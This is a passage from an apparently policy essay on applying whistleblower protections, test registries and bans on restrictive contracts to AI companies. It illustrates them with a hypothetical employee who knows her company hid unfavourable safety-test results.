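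Even a successful case might cost OpenAI very little. If 500 people signed, as volunteers estimated, a fine at Foot Locker's rate would be about $500,000. Daniel Kokotajlo alone risked equity worth more than three times that by refusing to sign.

### Applying these remedies to AI

Suppose an AI company tests five times whether its new model will help someone attack a power grid. The model refuses three times and helps twice, and the company publishes only the three refusals. An employee who ran the tests thinks customers should know about the other two results.

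If the company had been required to register the tests, everyone would know there had been five, and she might not need to say anything. If someone later used the model to cause a blackout, the victims' lawyers could demand her emails, as the states did with the tobacco companies. Rule 21F-17 might help her sooner. If the company had told investors that the model passed every test, she could report possible securities fraud, and no contract could stop her. If it had told investors nothing, the rule wouldn't cover her concern, which would be about safety. She couldn't safely give the two bad results to a newspaper in any of these cases.

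Legislators and courts also acted on all three problems after someone had measured the harm. Medical researchers had counted missing trials long before 2007. The states could add up what they had spent on treating smokers, and investors had lost heavily before Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act. AI has so far caused much less measurable harm, but waiting for that evidence would be reckless if the first large loss could be a catastrophe.

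Waiting helped Congress in one way, because by 2007 it knew exactly what companies had been leaving out of the journals. Someone designing a registry of AI tests today would have to guess which tests will matter in three years, and the registry would probably need revising every year.

A ban on restrictive contracts requires much less foresight. An official doesn't have to understand how a model works, or predict what it might do, to see that an agreement forbids staff to tell the government about a danger. Congress could extend Rule 21F-17's approach to reports about AI risks before anyone has been harmed, and make a company liable for the wording alone. The employee in the example still couldn't speak to the press, but she could take all five results to an official without first finding an investor whom the company had misled.
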